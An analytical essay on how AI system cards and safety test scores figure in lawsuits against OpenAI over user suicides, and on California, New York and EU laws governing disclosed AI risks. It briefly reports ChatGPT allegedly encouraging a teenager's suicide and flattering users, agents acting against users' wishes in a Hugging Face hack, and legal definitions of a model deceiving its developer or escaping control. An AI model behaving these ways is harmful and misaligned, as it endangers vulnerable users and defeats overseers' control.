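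How useful a system card is as evidence depends on the type of claim. The legal tests in this table come from the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed for the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | How a system card could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweigh the benefits | Test scores may help measure the risk, and a successor's better score may suggest that a safer design was possible |
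| Failure to warn | The company did not warn consumers of a danger that was known or knowable when it distributed the product | The card may show that the company knew, or that it gave some warning |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm | The card may show that the company foresaw the harm, or that it was working on it |

Claims of design defect and failure to warn can rest on strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. Claimants can also bring both claims as negligence, as the Raines do. Under either theory, claimants must show that the defect or missing warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which a system card rarely helps them do.

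Disclosure is a weak defence if the people at risk were unlikely to see it. The Raines argue that a careful company would have displayed the risk of dependence prominently, warned users not to substitute ChatGPT for human relationships, and told parents how to monitor their children's use. A passage deep in a technical report does none of this, though it would be more useful against an accusation that the company deliberately hid the risk.

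### How the Raines use the GPT-5 card

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and encouraged and assisted his suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

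In the amended complaint, the parents cite the GPT-5 system card of 7 August 2025, which includes results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category of a test that asked one harmful question at a time, and 73.5% in a test with several rounds of conversation.

The Raines infer that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated questions, although it designed the model for long conversations. They allege that this created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed the danger.

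The model's perfect score on single questions was a poor predictor of its score in longer exchanges. But if one test used harder questions, length alone may not explain the gap. The scores also don't show how OpenAI tested the model before launch. Outside red teamers worked with GPT-4o from March to June 2024, so testing was not limited to isolated questions. The parents would need internal records to show whether anyone had examined long conversations about suicide.

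Timing is a bigger problem for this argument, because OpenAI published the card almost four months after Adam's death. The card is direct evidence only of what the company knew by the time of publication. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. It wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The Raines leave open whether the company found the weakness before launch or in the following months.

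They also allege that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after their suit exposed its testing method. However, the company had published the lower score 19 days before they sued. That was too late to help Adam, but it makes it harder to support the accusation that OpenAI was still concealing the flaw.

The parents call the weakness a critical defect, but later describe OpenAI's emphasis on it as a distraction. In their view, the main fault was a change to ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines allege that this change put engagement before safety. If a jury accepts that account, the system card may matter much less than the old and new rules.

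The GPT-5 card would be stronger evidence for someone harmed after its publication. OpenAI published the 73.5% score and restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, so it could not plausibly deny knowing the result from then on.

### The warning missing from the main arguments

The timing of the GPT-4o card is more useful to the Raines, because OpenAI published its warning about emotional reliance on 8 August 2024, before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September. OpenAI also suggested that a model that remembers details could encourage dependence, which closely matches part of their case.

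Yet the Raines do not name the system card when they list how OpenAI knew of the danger. They cite its moderation systems, data on users, industry research, a remark by Altman, and warnings from OpenAI's safety team and outside experts. They also cite reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

Other complaints also rely on different evidence:

- In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in 2026 over the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian, the passage on humanlike design cites Altman's praise for the film *Her*, about a man who falls in love with an AI. The passage on sycophancy cites OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update.
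- Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) supports the allegation that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous with a safety researcher's criticism of the company's priorities.
- In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks, who blames ChatGPT for a mental health crisis, alleges that OpenAI knew of the risks and released the product "without a single warning to consumers".

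Lawyers may prefer employees' remarks to system cards as evidence because the remarks are more dramatic. A jury will probably remember an employee saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe. In the more cautious GPT-4o system card, OpenAI described testers' attachment to the model as apparently benign and promised further study, which its lawyers could present as responsible behaviour.

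The warning shows that OpenAI foresaw emotional dependence, but a court would still have to decide whether the company should have foreseen that dependence could contribute to a suicide. Data on an individual user can be more specific than this warning. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. If so, the company had information about the danger to Adam in particular, though it might dispute whether an automated flag amounts to knowledge.

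### OpenAI's defences

When the Raines sued, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing (Fortune, 2025). In its answer to the lawsuit that November, it denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither response directly addresses what the parents infer from the two scores in the GPT-5 card.

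OpenAI also disputes that product law applies. It describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges accept this, the strict liability claims could fail whatever the system cards contain. The negligence claims could survive because they do not depend on ChatGPT being a product.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies two more unresolved issues. One is whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as free speech. The other is whether Section 230, a US law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post, covers them. The law applies less clearly to text that a company's own model writes. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge rejected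 the free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed. That decision is encouraging for the Raines but does not bind a California state court.

A general warning in a system card is weakest as evidence when the harm depends on another person's crime. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case because it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. A card that discusses violent requests in general would not counter that argument, but records of what the gunman told ChatGPT might.

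### The California cases

In early February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). He recommended San Francisco as the venue and paused the cases until they had a trial judge. Coordination lets one court handle questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the cases as arising from GPT-4o.

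The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused discovery motions, which lawyers file when the two sides disagree over what evidence to hand over. Discovery could produce the internal reports behind a system card. Those reports might show whether staff recommended a safeguard that managers rejected, which the published card probably wouldn't reveal.

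Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. KQED reported on 1 December, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

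Courts have ruled in related cases, but none of the rulings settles that question. In April 2026, OpenAI failed to halt a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman who had sued. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order therefore kept an existing restriction on one user and did not change ChatGPT for anyone else.

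### Suits over misleading safety claims

State attorneys general can bring a deceptive advertising claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They can compare what OpenAI told the public with how the product behaved or what the company knew. System cards suit this comparison well because they record what OpenAI had reported about a model while advertising it.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair practices and a public nuisance, and asks the court to stop the conduct. It objects to advertising that presents ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable on subjects such as health. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care and that it had kept improving the product's responses with expert help, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed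 GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

In its sections on teenagers and humanlike design, Florida cites research and press reports but no system card. One source is a research trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab to follow up on a risk it had warned about in 2024. Florida uses the trial's finding that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT as evidence against the company. The finding does not prove that heavier use caused these problems, but it helps Florida show that OpenAI had reason to investigate.

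Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, but filed separately in their own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

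These states do use OpenAI's disclosures, citing its admissions about the hack of Hugging Face when they discuss agents that act against their users' wishes. Iowa also makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider similar allegations at the same time and reach different conclusions. A company in this position could change its product nationwide to satisfy the strictest court.

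*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits are using California's laws on unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

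Those warnings show that the leaders took the danger seriously, but they are predictions about future systems, so they are less useful than a test result for proving that a particular model is unsafe or a particular business practice is unfair. The nonprofits are also asking for a much broader remedy than a safeguard or compensation for an injury.

### Product changes after the suits

OpenAI made several relevant changes in the months after the Raines sued:

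| Date | OpenAI's action | Time since the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to emergency services | Same day |
| 2 September 2025 | Promised parental controls within a month | 7 days |
| 29 September 2025 | Launched parental controls | 34 days |
| January 2026 | Began estimating which users are under 18 | About 5 months |
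| 13 February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | More than 5 months |

The evidence that the lawsuit led to a product change is strongest for parental controls, because they came quickly and match the parents' complaint that families could not see the danger. But as with the October 2025 update, the suit probably sped up work that had already begun.

The Raines call the controls superficial because families must find them and turn them on. They also allege that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. Florida's later filing, however, acknowledges that parents who have linked their accounts can receive alerts in limited situations. OpenAI may have changed the feature between the two filings, or the lawyers may have described the same feature differently.

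Age estimation has a weaker link to the suits. In an October 2025 post that the Raines reproduce, Altman connected age checks with a plan to give adults more freedom, including access to erotica. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to separate adults from teenagers, as well as legal and protective reasons. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification or gatekeeping. Estimating age is different from verifying it, but the allegation is hard to reconcile with the age-estimation system OpenAI had announced five months earlier.

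It is harder to tell why OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The Raines had criticised the company for keeping the model available, and more lawsuits followed theirs. OpenAI cited low usage when explaining why it retired older models, though a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to present a withdrawal as an admission of danger. The timing is consistent with a legal motive but is only weak evidence of one.

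Altman's post is also evidence that the suits did not make OpenAI more cautious in every decision. Seven weeks after the Raines sued, he promised to relax restrictions and offer a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. He also said ChatGPT could act like a friend if the user wanted.

The Raines most want ChatGPT to go back to refusing conversations about self-harm. A fixed rule would be easy to test, but a refusal alone could leave someone in crisis without help. They also cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT say it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. This would help users more than a refusal, and outsiders could still check whether ChatGPT did it.

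### Whether liability discourages disclosure

If courts treat published warnings as evidence of guilt, companies may publish fewer of them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported a poor score for its older model on a more realistic test, then faced an accusation of concealment based partly on that score. If it had tested only single questions, the card would have contained only the 100% score. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to run fewer realistic tests or describe the results more vaguely.

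One reply is that a company can be liable even if it publishes nothing. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers it could have known about as well as those it knew about, so failing to test is not a complete defence. Employees can testify, and courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. A warning that managers read and kept private would probably look worse to a jury than one they published. Most of the complaints also rely more on former employees, blog posts and chat logs than on system cards, so a company that stopped publishing cards would still face much of the same evidence.

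These replies are less convincing for a risk that nobody has measured. Discovery can uncover test results that a company withheld, but if the company never ran the only test that would have revealed a weakness, it is hard to prove that the weakness was knowable.

California has dealt with a similar problem for repairs. A claimant generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, a rule meant to avoid discouraging repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court declined to apply this rule to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a product dangerous merely to avoid creating evidence, since more injuries would bring more lawsuits.

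That reasoning applies less well to disclosure. A company that leaves out a test result can still fix the product privately, so the omission doesn't necessarily lead to more injuries. Researchers, customers and regulators lose out, because they would have learned from the result.

OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance, the risk at the centre of these suits, two months after the Raines sued. It was still reporting on the subject in September 2026, including when scores fell. This is evidence against the prediction that litigation would quickly end such disclosures, though it covers only one company and one risk, and outsiders cannot see which results OpenAI's lawyers removed.

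## What the law requires after a risk is disclosed

A statute can set duties before a product is released, whereas a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models, but these mainly concern catastrophes. Other laws deal with chatbots that people become attached to. Only one of them would clearly require a company to act on a finding of emotional reliance, and its main duties begin in July 2027 and protect only children.

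The laws create three kinds of duty:

- **A duty to publish:** the company must report what it found. It can report a bad result, release the model anyway and still comply.
- **A duty to follow its own framework:** the company must do what it promised in its safety framework. The duty is only as strong as the promise.
- **A duty to reduce a risk:** the company must act on the risk whatever it promised, and a regulator or court can decide whether it did enough.

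| Law | Harms covered | Response required | Who can check or enforce | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Catastrophes | Follow own framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophes | Follow own framework | Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
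| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models, in force | Systemic risks | Assess and reduce the risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation, in force | Significant harm from manipulation | Keep the system off the market | National authorities | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 243, in force | Mainly suicide and self-harm | Adopt listed safeguards | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
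| California's SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | Harm to children | Reasonably reduce the risk | Auditors, prosecutors, injured children | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, plus damages |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to propose a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

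California's SB 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer can include this summary in a system card. It must also write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before a release.

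A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Ordinary political persuasion doesn't fit this definition, and neither does emotional reliance, even if it contributes to many separate deaths.

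The rules for reporting incidents are similarly narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of qualifying incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could easily meet none of these conditions. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

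No one routinely inspects developers' compliance. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

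The law protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These cover risks that a system card might miss if the company never releases the model, but the summaries are confidential.

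Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as an attempt to rely on companies' expertise while letting the government verify their claims, but adds that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing exact test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty of reasonable care, which can stay the same as the tests change.

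### How a company could comply by changing its framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but allows the developer to change that framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the new version can be less strict than the old one.

Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model that crosses a cyber threshold without a specific safeguard. Its new model crosses the threshold, and the safeguard isn't ready. If the company releases the model anyway, it violates its framework and risks a penalty. If it raises the threshold first, it can release the same model and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might not learn of the change until after the launch. The Attorney General could argue that the previously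 published version still applied on release day, but the statute does not explicitly settle this.

A company can also interpret its framework loosely. Anthropic, for example, chose a narrow reading of one of its biological thresholds after testing a model that might have crossed it. A company can also write exceptions in advance, as OpenAI did for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A company that used such an exception as written would be following its framework.

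A company can't simply delete its framework, which must still cover ten subjects, including thresholds and safeguards. It must also publish its reasons for each material change, which would make a sudden change before a launch embarrassing. Zhu's study of framework revisions found that companies often failed to identify what they had weakened, so requiring them to justify these changes could improve on past practice. But the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. OpenAI gave a brief reason when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and a similar explanation might satisfy SB 53.

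Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A specific commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, so a cautious lawyer might replace a numerical threshold with a word such as "substantial". A legal minimum for safeguards would reduce this incentive, but SB 53 doesn't set one.

### New York and the federal attempt to override state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk says the main duty of large developers is to implement,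 publish and follow a framework.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have escaped this duty to act by editing its own framework. The amendments replaced this approach with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

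New York could still become stricter than California in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act. Those rules could require more detailed frameworks, but they would have to stay within the law's focus on catastrophic risk.

The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. An executive order signed by President Trump on 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government needs a court ruling against it, or an act of Congress or other valid federal rule that conflicts with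 it.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By mid-September, Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass AI legislation before the midterm elections, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

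SB 53 remained in force in December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the mix of state laws to survive the elections but thought a federal standard might follow. Congress could still override SB 53 with a weaker or stronger federal law.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to reduce risk, which SB 53 lacks. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risks come from the most advanced capabilities and can significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth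 of the threshold in California's SB 53.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Commission can use these powers even if the provider has followed its own framework.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that don't follow the code must show in another way that they comply.

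The safety chapter takes a signatory through a sequence of steps:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks.
2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. Compare the result with acceptance criteria that the company has set in its framework.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model, then assess it again.
5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

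A signatory can still loosen its acceptance criteria, as it can under SB 53, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new framework within five business days of confirming it. If the Commission thinks the new criteria are too lenient, it can rely on the duty in the act itself. California has no equivalent duty that its Attorney General could enforce.

The code requires signatories always to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code three months after removing persuasion from its own framework, and so agreed to assess a form of it for the EU. Readers of its system cards may never see the results, because the code requires public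 summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

Emotional reliance is not one of the four systemic risks, but signatories must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably count emotional reliance among these. It could also argue that attachment comes from a product's voice, memory and personality rather than from the advanced capabilities that the definition of systemic risk requires. The Commission would have to settle that question before it could treat launching the product unchanged as a violation.

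### Laws on manipulation and companion chatbots

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems, whatever their size. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

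A company can break this rule without intending the distortion, but regulators would still need to identify a banned technique or exploited weakness and link it to harmful behaviour. That would be difficult with a warm chatbot that many people enjoy too much, and much easier with one that makes lonely teenagers feel guilty for logging off. A separate part of the act, in force since August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, but it doesn't restrict a chatbot's humanlike manner.

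California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion, but the product's memory and personalities make it hard to argue that it falls outside the definition.

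Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who raise these subjects to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

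SB 243 doesn't require an operator to measure or reduce emotional reliance. An operator could comply even if its chatbot encouraged someone to give up their friends, as long as it gave the required notices and handled conversations about suicide properly. New York also has a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* singles out SB 243 for its focus on young people.

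California went much further with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents supported it, according to the California Senate. From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and then "reasonably mitigate" any it identifies. The relevant harms include severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm.

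The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also lists behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Much of it matches the concerns in OpenAI's 2024 warning:

- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest or claiming a special relationship with the child;
- excessive praise or flattery;
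- discouraging breaks.

By default, operators must turn off memory that carries over between conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the same protections.

SB 1119 also has gaps. The duty to mitigate depends on which risks the operator identifies, so a weak assessment could make the duty easier to meet. The operator must explain how it evaluated each harm and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, but it doesn't have to publish the full assessment. Outside audits should catch some weak assessments, but the first audit of existing products isn't due until 2029. After the first audit, the operator needs another before releasing a substantial change that its own assessment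 shows to be riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

Lawmakers also narrowed the bill before passing it. The earlier versions recorded by CalMatters (2026) allowed punitive damages and included a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors. Under the final law, an injured child can sue over missing safeguards such as those listed above, but not directly over a failure to mitigate a risk in the assessment. Only public prosecutors can enforce the duty to mitigate those risks.

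Replacing SB 243's protections with those in SB 1119 may also leave children with less protection temporarily. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and the replacement duties begin on 1 July. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. Read literally, the old duties end six months before the new ones begin.

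### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, limit the effects on children, warn users and parents, and make money from engagement.

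These questions are close to the ones a reader would need answered to trace a risk from a system card to a product. Unlike outside researchers, the FTC can compel companies to answer them. But it used a power meant for studying an industry, so the companies had to provide information, not change their products. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published its findings or announced a case resulting from the inquiry. It cannot be determined whether the inquiry led any of the companies to add a safeguard.

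The FTC can separately bring cases over deceptive safety claims, much like the states' suits against OpenAI. But a company might be able to resolve such a case by changing its advertising rather than the chatbot.

### One unchanged launch under each law

Suppose a large developer reports in a system card that its new chatbot encourages emotional reliance more often than the previous one, among both adults and teenagers, but releases it without a new safeguard. The chatbot has memory and a friendly personality, and is available in California, New York and the EU.

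| Law | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish its catastrophic-risk results; nothing about emotional reliance |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Reduce the risk if it counts as systemic; under the code, justify accepting what remains |
| EU ban on manipulation | Change or withdraw the chatbot if it uses a banned technique and significant harm is likely |
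| SB 243 | Give the required notices and maintain a suicide protocol; no change to address reliance |
| SB 1119 | From July 2027, take reasonable measures to protect children; nothing comparable for adults |
| FTC inquiry | Answer the FTC's questions if it received an order; no product change |

In December 2026, the company could probably release the model in California without breaking any of the state laws in the table. SB 53 would not require it to disclose the finding. Even if the company had promised in its safety framework to act on emotional reliance, the promise might be unenforceable under SB 53, because the law defines a framework as procedures for catastrophic risk.

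The EU rules are less certain. The Commission could cite a worse test score as a reason to ask for more evidence, but the score would not prove manipulation or a systemic risk. The number of users and the severity of the effects would matter more than how much the score changed. A company that had documented serious harm to many people would find it much harder to defend launching the product unchanged than one that had found a slight increase in clingy replies.

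SB 1119 would make the biggest difference because, after July 2027, the company would need to show what it had done to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it. The company might argue that its existing training was a reasonable measure, and a court would have to decide whether it was still reasonable after the company's own test showed a decline. The company could also exclude children and leave the model unchanged for adults.

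### Enforcement so far

None of these laws appears to have led to a public penalty against a major AI developer by early December 2026. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, the Commission had held the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, and two of the laws were not yet fully in effect. The lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

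The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned the meaning of OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a high cyber rating, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The Attorney General has not announced a case. If OpenAI's reading is correct, it complied, and it could remove the ambiguity by editing the framework.

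Regulators have sometimes used older laws instead. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million for breaches of privacy law, including inadequate age checks. The decision did not depend on whether the app had made its users emotionally reliant on it.

The public may learn a little more about SB 53 in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must start issuing annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints. The reports will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers may be unable to match an incident to a particular model or system card.

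## How to make a disclosed risk require a response

Most current AI laws let a company publish a bad test result and launch the product anyway. The company's own rules, an auditor's contract or new legislation could create a firmer duty to respond.

Companies rarely document a response publicly when outsiders find a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations. The researchers judged that 179 revealed a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

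Some of these companies may have fixed the fault silently or without crediting the evaluator. A duty to respond would require them to show what they did.

### The seven parts of a response duty

**One named person** should be responsible for the risk and have the power to delay a release. A company could evade this by naming a committee or a junior manager. The evasion would be visible if someone else signed the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in detail.

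The company should measure the risk with a test that tracks the harm. It could avoid having to respond by picking a test its model already passes, or by changing the test whenever scores fall. Near-perfect scores from the start and a jump in scores when the test changes are both warning signs. Running the old and new tests on both the old and new models would show how much of the jump came from the test.

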